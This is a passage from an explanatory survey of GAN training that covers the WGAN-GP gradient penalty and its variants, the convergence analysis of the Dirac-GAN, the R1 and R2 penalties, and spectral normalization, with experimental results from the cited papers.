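Step 5 differentiates a gradient, so it needs second derivatives of the network. Computing these makes WGAN-GP slower than spectral normalization. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but this caused no trouble in practice. Networks that used ELU, another common activation function, failed to train until Gulrajani and colleagues replaced it with a smoother one. For most experiments, they used the Adam optimizer with its momentum turned off.

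The critic must not contain batch normalization, because that makes each image's score depend on the other images in the batch, whereas the penalty treats each score as a function of a single image. Gulrajani and colleagues recommended layer normalization instead, which uses only values from the same image. The generator can keep batch normalization. Researchers still follow this rule. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), which generates pictures of bacteria from their genomes, compares seven network designs and replaces the critic in the five that contain batch normalization.

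### Results on images

To test whether the penalty makes training more reliable, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 designs at random from variations on DCGAN. The designs differed in depth (4 to 20 layers), width, activation functions and normalization. They trained each design with WGAN-GP and with the standard GAN loss on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then counted how many exceeded various Inception scores:

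| Minimum score | Only WGAN-GP | Both | Only standard GAN | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 88 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.0 | 147 | 42 | 0 | 11 |
| 7.0 | 104 | 5 | 1 | 90 |
| 8.0 | 34 | 0 | 1 | 165 |

In total, 189 designs passed 5.0 with WGAN-GP and 42 with the standard loss. At 7.0, slightly below the 7.24 that an ordinary DCGAN scored, the totals were 109 and 6. These gaps are too large to be chance, but the normalization differed as well as the loss. Where a design called for normalization in the discriminator, the standard GAN used batch normalization and WGAN-GP used layer normalization. Gulrajani and colleagues also warned that the designs were picked to show where their method works and were not a representative sample.

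Unlike this test, a smaller one on bedroom photographs included weight clipping. It compared four training methods on a DCGAN and six variations of it, and only WGAN-GP trained every design with a single set of hyperparameters. One variation used 101-layer residual networks for both generator and critic, which Gulrajani and colleagues believed no one had successfully trained in a GAN before.

On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP learned faster than the clipped WGAN and reached a higher Inception score, even with the same optimizer and learning rate. A standard DCGAN learned faster than WGAN-GP in wall-clock time, though its score fluctuated more at the end. With equivalent networks, DCGAN and WGAN-GP produced images of similar quality. The penalty helped mainly by making larger networks trainable. A residual network trained with WGAN-GP scored 7.86, against 7.72 for the best earlier method that used no class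 labels and 6.16 for a DCGAN. With labels it scored 8.42, second to a method that reached 8.59.

### Training a generator of text

SeqGAN used a policy gradient because sampled characters are discrete, so the critic's gradient cannot pass through them to the generator. Gulrajani and colleagues removed the sampling instead. They represented each real character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that character and 0 everywhere else. The generator, a convolutional network, turned random noise into 32 vectors of probabilities, one for each character in the sequence. These vectors went straight into the critic, so its gradient could pass back through them to the generator. The generated text is the most probable character at each position.

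A discriminator can exploit this arrangement, because the vectors for real text contain only ones and zeros, and those for generated text almost never do. In a three-letter alphabet where the real letter is $(1,0,0)$, a perfect discriminator rejects both $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ and $(0.98,0.01,0.01)$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum for both. The Wasserstein distance, which here is the Euclidean distance to the real letter, falls from 0.245 for the first to 0.0245 for the second. Gulrajani and colleagues could not get comparable text from a standard GAN, though they did not claim it was impossible.

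*Sobolev GAN* (2017) successfully repeated the experiment with both WGAN-GP and another limit on the critic's gradient. Fisher GAN, which limits the size of the critic's scores but not their slope, failed on the same task. This supports the view that the slope is what matters when a text generator learns through the critic's gradient.

The text itself was poor. The model was trained on news sentences cut to 32 characters, and a typical output was "It was not the annuas were plogr". In *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, Press, Bar and colleagues (2017) found that 64.4% of the model's words appeared in a held-out set of real text, but only 25.9% of its two-word sequences and 0.4% of its four-word sequences did. They kept the WGAN-GP loss but used recurrent networks, which produce characters one after another, and trained them on gradually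 longer sequences that began with real text. The three figures rose to 87.7%, 54.1% and 3.8%.

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, asked people to rate sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. A convolutional WGAN-GP model averaged 1.88, an ordinary language model 3.37 and real sentences 4.27. Versions of SeqGAN scored between 2.78 and 3.49, but they were pretrained as ordinary language models, while the WGAN-GP model had no pretraining. Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, also found that text GANs did substantially worse than the best language models.

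*Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) argues that the critic can still easily tell the generator's probabilities from the one-hot vectors of real text. A slope limit keeps the gradient from vanishing when this happens, but the generator may then learn to output sharper probabilities before it learns to spell. The paper therefore passes the real text through another network that turns it into probabilities too.

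### Points the penalty never checks

The penalty limits the critic's slope only at the sampled blends. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, pointed out that early in training these blends can be far from the real data, so the critic's slope near the real data may be unconstrained. They found that their own method kept the norm of the critic's gradient at real CIFAR-10 images closer to 1 than WGAN-GP did. The blends also move as the generator changes, and *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that high learning rates could destabilize WGAN-GP.

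Gulrajani and colleagues had already said that enforcing the constraint everywhere is intractable, and that enforcing it along lines between real and generated samples seems to be enough in practice. On toy data, Petzka and colleagues applied the penalty at real and generated samples with added noise, instead of at blends of the two, and got similar results.

Wei and colleagues added a second term to the loss. They passed each real image through the critic twice, randomly switching off some of its units each time (a technique called dropout), and penalized the difference between the two scores. This raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.86 to 8.12. With only 1,000 training images and a smaller network, the score rose from 2.98 to 5.13. Dropout without the new term reached 4.29, so more than half of that gain came from dropout alone. The new term is only loosely a Lipschitz condition,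 since it penalizes any difference between the two scores without measuring a distance between inputs.

One could instead compare the critic's scores for two samples and penalize it if the scores differ by more than the distance between the samples. Petzka and colleagues found that this worked on toy data but was very unstable on CIFAR-10. Adler and Lunz suggested that this is because comparing two nearby samples measures the slope only in the direction between them, while the norm of the gradient covers all directions at once.

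### One-sided penalties

The penalty in WGAN-GP is two-sided: it penalizes slopes below 1 as well as above. Petzka and colleagues argued that the theory does not justify penalizing low slopes. The proof that the optimal critic's gradient has norm 1 covers only lines between matched samples, but WGAN-GP pairs samples at random. The proof also assumes that the critic is differentiable, which can be false at the samples themselves. Suppose the real data is a single point at 0 and half of the generated samples are at −1 and half at 1. The optimal critic is $1-|x|$, whose slope jumps from 1 to −1 at the real point. A smooth network that approximates this critic must have slope zero at its peak, where the two-sided penalty is $\lambda$.

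They proposed a one-sided penalty, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2]$, which is zero for any slope up to 1. It doesn't need to reward steepness, because the rest of the loss already does. On toy data with $\lambda=10$, the two-sided penalty learned neither a good critic nor a good generator, though it did much better with $\lambda=1$. The one-sided penalty worked with $\lambda=10$ and gave the same results with $\lambda=100$. The best Inception scores on CIFAR-10 differed less:

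| $\lambda$ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

Gulrajani and colleagues had compared the one-sided and two-sided penalties across random designs. The two-sided penalty scored higher in 100 cases and the one-sided in 77, which was not a statistically significant difference. When Petzka and colleagues gave both versions class labels, with $\lambda=10$, the two-sided penalty scored slightly higher, at 8.54 against 8.46. The evidence therefore favors the one-sided penalty because it is less sensitive to $\lambda$, not because it produces better images at the usual setting. Petzka and colleagues also found that with $\lambda=5$ on CIFAR-10, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty. This made it effectively one-sided, which explains why the two can perform alike.

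The two versions differ most when the generator is perfect. No critic can then score real samples higher than generated ones on average, so a flat critic does as well as any other, but the two-sided penalty still adds $\lambda$ to its loss. Researchers later proved that WGAN-GP can fail to converge even on a toy problem, and Shirvani lists penalties with a target slope of zero as one way to ensure local convergence.

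### The choice of distance

The slope of a critic between two inputs is the change in its score divided by the distance between them, so it depends on how one measures distance. Adler and Lunz pointed out that WGAN-GP, by using the Euclidean length of the gradient, implicitly measures the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. Two images can be far apart by this measure but look nearly the same, for instance if one is a slightly shifted copy of the other.

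For any norm on images other than the Euclidean one, the penalty must use the matching *dual norm* of the gradient, which is the most the score can rise per unit of distance. For example, the score $3x_1+4x_2$ has Lipschitz constant 5 under the Euclidean distance. If the distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, a step of length 1 can raise both coordinates by 1, so the constant is 7. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the score rises fastest when only $x_2$ changes, so the constant is 4.

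Adler and Lunz trained WGANs with several norms. On CIFAR-10, a norm that heavily weights the largest pixel differences gave an Inception score of 8.31, and one that emphasizes an image's large-scale structure gave 8.26. Both beat the published WGAN-GP score of 7.86. Their own version with the usual norm also scored slightly above 7.86, which they credited to their rules for setting $\lambda$ and the target slope, so the change of norm explains only part of the gain. Progressive GAN, which kept the usual norm but enlarged its networks during training and used a target slope of 750, scored 8.80.

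Euclidean distance is a crude measure of how much a text has changed. Any two different one-hot characters are $\sqrt2$ apart, so replacing one character always moves a sentence by $\sqrt2$, whether the result is a harmless misspelling or turns "now" into "not". In either case, a 1-Lipschitz critic's score can change by at most $\sqrt2$.

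## 2017 to 2018: proofs of convergence and the R1 penalty

The argument for the Wasserstein GAN assumes an optimal critic, in which case the generator reduces the Wasserstein distance. In practice the critic is never quite optimal, and every update of one network changes the task of the other. From 2017, several researchers studied whether GAN training converges rather than which distance it minimizes.

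*Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) studied training near the equilibrium, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Training converges locally if it settles at this point whenever it starts close enough. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that a GAN with the original loss converges locally under certain conditions, while a Wasserstein GAN can circle the equilibrium forever. One condition is that every generator close to the equilibrium covers exactly the same region as the data. This may hold if the data fills the whole space, but images probably lie near a thin surface, and a slight change to the generator can move its outputs off that surface. Nagarajan and Kolter could relax the condition only by assuming more about the discriminator.

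Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed that training can fail to converge without this condition. Their counterexample is a GAN small enough to solve by hand.

### The Dirac-GAN

In the Dirac-GAN, every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator's raw score is $s(x)=\psi x$, a line with slope $\psi$. Each network has a single weight, and the equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$.

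Write $f(t)=\log\sigma(t)$ for the logarithm in the standard loss. The real sample always scores 0, so the objective is $f(0)+f(-\psi\theta)$, which the discriminator increases and the generator decreases. If both take infinitely small steps at the same time, the weights change at the rates

$$\dot\theta = f'(-\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=-f'(-\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

Suppose the generator starts at $\theta=1$ and the discriminator is flat. The discriminator tilts so that scores fall toward the right, which moves the generator left, toward the data. The tilt keeps growing while $\theta$ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0. The generator therefore overshoots, the discriminator gradually tilts the other way, and the same thing happens in reverse. With these two rates, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, so $(\theta,\psi)$ moves around a circle and gets no closer to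 the equilibrium.

Real training takes steps of finite size, and when both networks update simultaneously, each step moves them further from the equilibrium, whatever the learning rate. Close to the equilibrium, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance by about 1.00125 per step, or about 3.5 over 1,000 steps. Mescheder and colleagues found that when the networks took turns updating, they cycled around the equilibrium without approaching it. Giving the two networks different learning rates did not help either. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, later derived equations that account for the error from finite steps.

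Training with the non-saturating loss does converge if the steps are infinitely small, but extremely slowly. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{8/t}$, where one unit of time $t$ is 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. It takes about 800 units to come within 0.1 and about 80,000 to come within 0.01.

The underlying problem is that the loss doesn't push the discriminator to become flat. Once $\theta=0$, the real and generated samples are the same point, which scores 0 whatever the slope. Something similar can happen with images if the data lies on a thin surface. The discriminator's score can slope steeply perpendicular to the surface without affecting its loss, because no samples lie off it, but that slope still moves the generator away from the data.

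### Eigenvalues near the equilibrium

Close to an equilibrium, the rates of change are almost linear in the weights, so a matrix (the Jacobian) describes them. For the standard loss $f'(0)=\tfrac12$, and the Dirac-GAN's matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues determine how training behaves near the equilibrium. With an eigenvalue $a+bi$, the distance from the equilibrium changes as $e^{at}$ while the weights rotate around it at $b$ radians per unit of time. Training converges locally if every $a$ is negative and the learning rate is small enough. Here the eigenvalues are $\pm0.5i$, so $a=0$ and the weights rotate around the equilibrium at a constant distance.

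Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, had already shown that a negative $a$ may not be enough in practice. With simultaneous updates, the learning rate must be below $2|a|/(a^2+b^2)$. For eigenvalues of $-0.25\pm0.43i$ the limit is about 2, but for $-0.001\pm0.5i$ it is 0.008. When they trained a GAN on a ring of eight narrow Gaussians, most eigenvalues near the equilibrium had $a$ very close to 0. The Dirac-GAN suggests that this happens because data that is only close to a thin surface pushes the discriminator very weakly towards flattening out.

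*The Numerics of GANs* proposed consensus optimization, which penalizes both networks for the size of the gradients of their losses with respect to their weights. This makes the Dirac-GAN converge, but in deep networks it can create new points where training stops without solving the problem.

### Why a target slope of one fails

A Wasserstein critic for the Dirac-GAN has the same form, $\psi x$, but its slope must stay between −1 and 1. The best slope is −1 when the generator is to the right of the data and 1 when it is to the left, so the slope must change by 2 whenever the generator crosses 0. The gradient of the critic's loss has size $|\theta|$, so near the equilibrium its updates are far too small to make this change. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the generator at 0.01, five critic updates change the slope by only 0.0005. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the WGAN generally does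 not converge here with any fixed learning rate and any fixed number of critic updates per generator update.

WGAN-GP fails for a different reason. Its penalty is proportional to $(|\psi|-1)^2$, which draws the slope toward 1 or −1 and away from the equilibrium value of 0. If the penalty is $\tfrac12(|\psi|-1)^2$ and the learning rate is 0.01, each critic update near the equilibrium changes the slope by about 0.01, however close the weights are to it, so the slope can't settle at 0. Even if the generator matches the data exactly, a critic with a slope of 1 moves it away at the next update. Shirvani gives the same explanation for GANs in general, that the generator stops only if the input gradient is zero at real data.

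Mescheder and colleagues stressed that both results depend on the fixed number of critic updates and that training might converge if the critic stayed exactly optimal. They acknowledged that WGAN-GP works well on images, which their analysis does not explain.

### From noise to a penalty

Instance noise is Gaussian noise added to both real and generated samples before the discriminator scores them. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed it to make the two distributions overlap. *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) notes that another early proposal was to reduce the noise gradually during training.

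Mescheder and colleagues found that adding noise to the samples also makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally. When $\theta=0$, the noisy real and generated samples have the same distribution around 0, so a steep discriminator gives confident scores to points that are equally likely to be real or generated. Because of the logarithm in the loss, a confident mistake lowers the discriminator's objective more than an equally confident success raises it, so the best slope is zero. This effect depends on the curvature of the logarithm, which the WGAN's loss lacks, so noise would not stop the WGAN's rotation.

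In a space with thousands of dimensions, it takes many noisy copies of each image to average out the noise. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, calculated the average effect of the noise instead. If the noise $\xi$ has a small variance $v$ in every coordinate, then for any smooth function $u$

$$\mathbb{E}[u(x+\xi)]\approx u(x)+\frac v2\,\Delta u(x)$$

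where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$. The slope of $u$ does not appear, because the noise is as likely to go one way as the other. Roth and colleagues applied this to both terms of the GAN objective, $\log D$ and $\log(1-D)$. Each then splits into a part that contains $\Delta D$ and a part that contains the squared gradient. For the optimal discriminator, $p_{\text{data}}/D$ equals $p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$, so the two parts with $\Delta D$ cancel. What remains is a penalty on the discriminator:

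$$\frac v2\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[(1-D(x))^2\|\nabla s(x)\|^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}\big[D(x)^2\|\nabla s(x)\|^2\big]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the raw score and $D=\sigma(s)$. The penalty is zero-centered, meaning that it penalizes any nonzero slope. Each sample's weight depends on how well the discriminator classifies it. A real sample with $D=0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, but one with $D=0.9$ has a weight of only 0.01. The cancellation is exact only for the optimal discriminator, so the formula is a heuristic for any other discriminator.

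Roth and colleagues tested the penalty on seven Gaussians on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, a small version of the thin-surface problem. The GAN without a penalty collapsed in every run after about 50,000 iterations, while the penalized one kept going well beyond 200,000. On photographs, the penalty worked with several network designs known to be hard to train, and it made training take about 1.4 times as long. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalized GAN's discriminator rejected essentially all the unpenalized GAN's images, while the unpenalized GAN's discriminator accepted essentially all the penalized GAN's images. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the unpenalized discriminator had learned to recognize little beyond its own generator's faults.

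### R1 and R2

Mescheder and colleagues simplified this penalty by dropping the weights and using only one kind of sample. R1 penalizes the slope at real samples, and R2 penalizes it at generated ones:

$$R_1=\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla s(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}\|\nabla s(x)\|^2$$

Only the discriminator's loss includes the penalty. With $\gamma=10$, an average squared slope of 0.25 adds 1.25 to that loss. Like the penalty in WGAN-GP, R1 and R2 apply only at sampled points.

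In the Dirac-GAN the slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both equal $\tfrac\gamma2\psi^2$. This puts $-\gamma$ in the bottom right corner of the matrix, and the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac\gamma2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

The last column of the table comes from these linear equations. It gives the generator's distance from the data after 20 units of time (2,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01) as a fraction of its initial distance, assuming that the initial distance is small and the discriminator starts out flat.

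| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behavior | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever | 84% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | Spirals inward | 0.2% |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Approaches without circling | 0.05% |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | Approaches slowly without circling | 7% |

The 84% for $\gamma=0$ depends only on where the generator is on its circle. The critical value is $\gamma=1$, the weakest penalty that removes the rotation. A stronger penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that it barely moves the generator, which is why $\gamma=2$ is slower than $\gamma=0.5$. Near the equilibrium, noise of variance $v$ acts like a penalty with $\gamma=v/2$, so the critical noise variance is 2. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeats the analysis for a loss that scores real and generated samples in pairs, and again finds rotation without a penalty and local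 convergence with one.

The discriminator still guides the generator when the penalty's target slope is zero. With $\gamma=1$, the discriminator's best slope has size 0.40 when the generator is at distance 1 from the data, 0.05 at distance 0.1, and zero when it reaches the data. The best Wasserstein critic has a slope of size 1 at both nonzero distances.

### The local convergence theorem

Mescheder and colleagues then proved that R1 and R2 make general GANs converge locally, even when the data lies on a thin surface. The theorem makes these assumptions:

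- Some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly.
- At the equilibrium, the discriminator's raw score is zero on the real data and throughout a small neighborhood of it. The discriminator is therefore flat around the data as well as on it.
- The loss is curved at a score of zero, as the standard logarithmic loss is. A variant of the proof covers the WGAN's straight loss.
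- The discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the data. The proof also needs a technical condition, since many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and these settings must form smooth surfaces.

If the learning rate is small enough and training starts close enough to the equilibrium, both simultaneous and alternating gradient descent then converge. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

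The proof follows the Dirac-GAN, with blocks in place of single numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-K^\top\\K&-Q\end{pmatrix}$$

The block $K$ describes how a change in the generator alters the discriminator's gradient, and $Q$ describes how strongly the loss and the penalty return the discriminator to its equilibrium. All eigenvalues have negative real parts if every change in the generator has some effect through $K$ and $Q$ counteracts every change in the discriminator. Without a penalty, $Q$ does not counteract slopes perpendicular to the data surface, but with R1 or R2 it does.

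The top left corner is zero because the flat discriminator gives the same score to all generators near the equilibrium. If the generator moves slightly off the data, a flat discriminator has no slope to bring it back, so the theorem relies on the discriminator continuing to learn. The discriminator first tilts as it learns from the displaced samples, and the penalty flattens it again as the generator returns.

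Flatness is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Mescheder and colleagues also described "energy solutions", in which the discriminator's score has a ridge along the data and falls away on either side. The slope is zero on the data, but if the generator moves off the data, the slope directs it back. Under suitable conditions, such an equilibrium is stable without any penalty. The Dirac-GAN has no energy solutions because its discriminator is linear and so has no peak, but it does have them if the discriminator's score can also include a multiple of $x^2$.

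The theorem doesn't establish how close to the equilibrium training must start, or show that training from random weights will get that close. It also assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that updates use true averages. In practice, generators rarely match their data exactly, and updates use small random batches of samples. Mescheder and colleagues left both complications to future work. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but their image experiments used RMSProp.

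### Tests from two dimensions to a million pixels

It is hard to tell whether a GAN trained on images has converged, so Mescheder and colleagues began with four two-dimensional datasets, where they could estimate the Wasserstein-1 distance directly from samples. They trained six network designs on each dataset for 50,000 iterations, using no penalty, R1, R2, or WGAN-GP with either one or five critic updates per generator update. R1 and R2 performed about equally well, and slightly better than the other methods. The comparison slightly favored the penalized methods over unpenalized training, because Mescheder and colleagues reported each method's best result and the penalized methods had three times as many settings to choose from.

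On data that formed a circle, R1 and R2 produced discriminators that were flat around the data, as the theorem assumes. Unpenalized training and WGAN-GP ended in energy solutions. Reaching such solutions may be one reason WGAN-GP works in practice even though it fails on the Dirac-GAN.

On CIFAR-10, with a small network and no batch normalization, training was stable with R1 and R2 and unstable without a penalty. WGAN-GP also did well, which surprised Mescheder and colleagues. They suggested that it had either found an energy solution or was circling the equilibrium so closely that image quality was not affected.

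The differences were clearer on harder datasets. A single GAN trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels quickly suffered mode collapse without a penalty, but with R1 it trained stably and reached an Inception score of 30.2. In a separate comparison, R1 scored higher than WGAN-GP with one critic update per generator update instead of the usual five. R1 also worked at 256 by 256 pixels on photographs of faces, bedrooms, churches, bridges and towers.

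The largest test used celebrity faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Progressive GAN had reached this resolution by enlarging its networks in stages and using several other stabilizing techniques. Mescheder and colleagues used R1 and none of those techniques, training a full-size network from the start for about 300,000 iterations on four graphics cards. They judged the results by eye and gave no score, so the experiment shows that R1 can replace the staged training but not that the images were as good as Progressive GAN's.

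### Penalties at other points

A zero-centered penalty can also be applied at points other than those used by R1 and R2. In *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN*, Kim, Park and Hwang (2018) proved a related result for the WGAN's loss with a penalty on the squared slope at almost any set of points. Their main conditions are that these points come to include the real data as the generator approaches it, and that the equilibrium discriminator is flat at all of them. As in the theorem of Mescheder and colleagues, the equilibrium discriminator's score must be zero on and around the data. Squaring the slope matters because the squared slope is smooth at zero, while the slope itself, which WGAN-GP uses, has a kink there.

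Kim and colleagues compared several choices on CIFAR-10, using a residual network and the WGAN's loss throughout:

| Target slope | Where the penalty applies | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random blends of real and generated images (WGAN-GP) | 7.82 | 18.1 |
| 0 | Real images | 7.63 | 20.3 |
| 0 | Generated images | 7.63 | 20.9 |
| 0 | Random blends of real and generated images | 7.60 | 18.3 |
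| 0 | Midpoints between real and generated images | 7.86 | 16.4 |
| 0 | Blends of generated images with one fixed image of random pixels | 7.36 | 22.4 |

Training succeeded with all five zero-centered penalties, even the deliberately odd one in the last row, whereas weight clipping failed to produce images with this network. But WGAN-GP, which has no guarantee of local convergence, did better than the penalties applied at real or generated images, and only the midpoint penalty beat it on both measures. The runs used the hyperparameters from WGAN-GP's released code, which may have favored it. Even so, a proof that a method converges near the equilibrium evidently does not reliably predict small differences in image quality.

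## 2018: spectral normalization

A gradient penalty limits the discriminator's slope only at the points where the training program computes it. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, limits the weights instead. Weight clipping had also done this, but it limits each weight separately. Spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most that a layer can stretch its input.

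### The product bound

Since the stretches of successive layers multiply, the raw score $s$ of a ReLU discriminator with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_n$ satisfies

$$\|s\|_L \le \sigma_{\max}(W_1)\,\sigma_{\max}(W_2)\cdots\sigma_{\max}(W_n)$$

Miyato and colleagues divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value whenever the network scores a sample. Every factor in the product that bounds the Lipschitz constant is then 1, so the discriminator is 1-Lipschitz. An earlier method by Yoshida and Miyato, described in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), adds $\frac\lambda2\sum_l\sigma_{\max}(W_l)^2$ to the loss. That penalty pushes the largest singular values down but does not fix them at a set value.

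The product of the layers' spectral norms is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second multiplies by $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$. The bound is $3\times2=6$, but together the layers multiply by $\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 3, because they stretch different coordinates. After normalization, the layers are $\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac13)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,1)$, so the bound is 1 but the true constant is ½.

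Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is rarely practical. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product of the layers' spectral norms is arguably still the most popular bound for large networks, although it can be far too high.

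Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, measured the gap on CIFAR-10 by comparing the scores of 500 random pairs of generated images at intervals during training. For a spectrally normalized discriminator, whose nominal bound was 1, the largest ratio of score difference to distance between images stayed around 0.08. A sample this small can easily miss the steepest regions, so the discriminator's true Lipschitz constant may be well above 0.08.

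### Power iteration

Finding the largest singular value of an $m\times m$ matrix exactly takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes. This is too slow to repeat for every layer at every update, so Miyato and colleagues estimated it by power iteration. The method starts with a random vector $u$ and repeats

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad \sigma_{\max}(W)\approx u^\top W v$$

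Each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector that $W$ stretches most, so the vectors turn toward that direction. Take $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and start with $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

1. $W^\top u$ points along $(3,1)$, so $v=(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$.
2. $Wv=(9,1)/\sqrt{10}$, so $u=(9,1)/\sqrt{82}$.
3. The estimate is $u^\top Wv=\sqrt{82/10}\approx2.86$, and the true value is 3.

A second step gives 2.998. In training, one step per update is enough, because each update barely changes the weights and the program keeps $u$ from one update to the next, so the estimate keeps improving. When Miyato and colleagues checked the seven convolutional layers of a discriminator, the largest singular value after normalization mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05. In two layers, it was off by more than 0.1 early in training but then settled near 1.

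### The approximation for convolutions

Most layers of an image discriminator are convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. A convolution is equivalent to multiplication by a very large matrix. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives an example with 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. Miyato and colleagues instead flattened the kernel into a much smaller matrix and divided the weights by that matrix's largest singular value. A 3-by-3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels becomes a 64-by-576 matrix.

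The flattened matrix can understate how much the layer stretches an image. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with one channel and ⅓ in every position flattens to a row of nine numbers with length 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged. But when applied to an image of uniform brightness, the kernel adds up nine pixels and divides by three, which triples the brightness. Singla and Feizi proved that this is the largest possible gap for a kernel of that size. The maximum stretch of a layer with an $h\times w$ kernel is at most $\sqrt{hw}$ times that of its flattened matrix, if the kernel moves one pixel at a time and wraps around the edges. Their measurements on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, imply that the maximum stretch of its 3-by-3 layers was 1.6 to 2.7 times that of their flattened matrices.

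Discriminators trained this way are therefore not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. Miyato and colleagues argued that the difference is only a fixed factor. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018), Gouk, Frank and colleagues replied that it is easy to construct kernels for which the approximation is highly inaccurate, and showed how to run power iteration on the convolution itself. Residual networks loosen the guarantee further because their blocks add a layer's input to its output, which can double the distance between two inputs even if the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

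### Keeping more features in use

Weight normalization, an older method, scales each row of a weight matrix to length 1. The squares of the singular values then always add up to the number of rows, so one can grow only if others shrink. For example, both of these matrices have rows of length 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has singular values 1 and 1, and the second has $\sqrt2$ and 0. The second can therefore stretch its input more, but its output does not depend on the second coordinate. A discriminator benefits from large differences in score, so weight normalization favors matrices like the second, which use few features of the image. Weight clipping has the same flaw, because a clipped matrix stretches most when it responds to only one combination of its inputs.

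Spectral normalization restricts only the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix and lets the others be anything up to 1, so it doesn't favor layers that use fewer features. Miyato and colleagues compared the singular values of trained discriminators. In the first five layers, a few singular values dominated under clipping and weight normalization, while the values were more evenly spread under spectral normalization.

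Orthonormal regularization pushes all singular values toward 1, which prevents the discriminator from discarding unhelpful features. When Miyato and colleagues widened the final layer, image quality got worse with orthonormal regularization but not with spectral normalization.

### Comparison with gradient penalties

Spectral normalization depends only on the weights, so it limits the score's slope at every possible image, not just at the blends that WGAN-GP samples. A gradient penalty, however, measures the slope of the whole network directly instead of bounding it with a loose product of per-layer limits. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty may therefore waste less of the network's capacity.

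Spectral normalization also takes less compute than a gradient penalty, since a step of power iteration is fast and needs no second derivatives. On CIFAR-10 it took about 10–20% longer than weight normalization but was much faster than WGAN-GP. On STL-10, a more varied set of photographs at 48 by 48 pixels, it took almost the same time as a GAN with no normalization.

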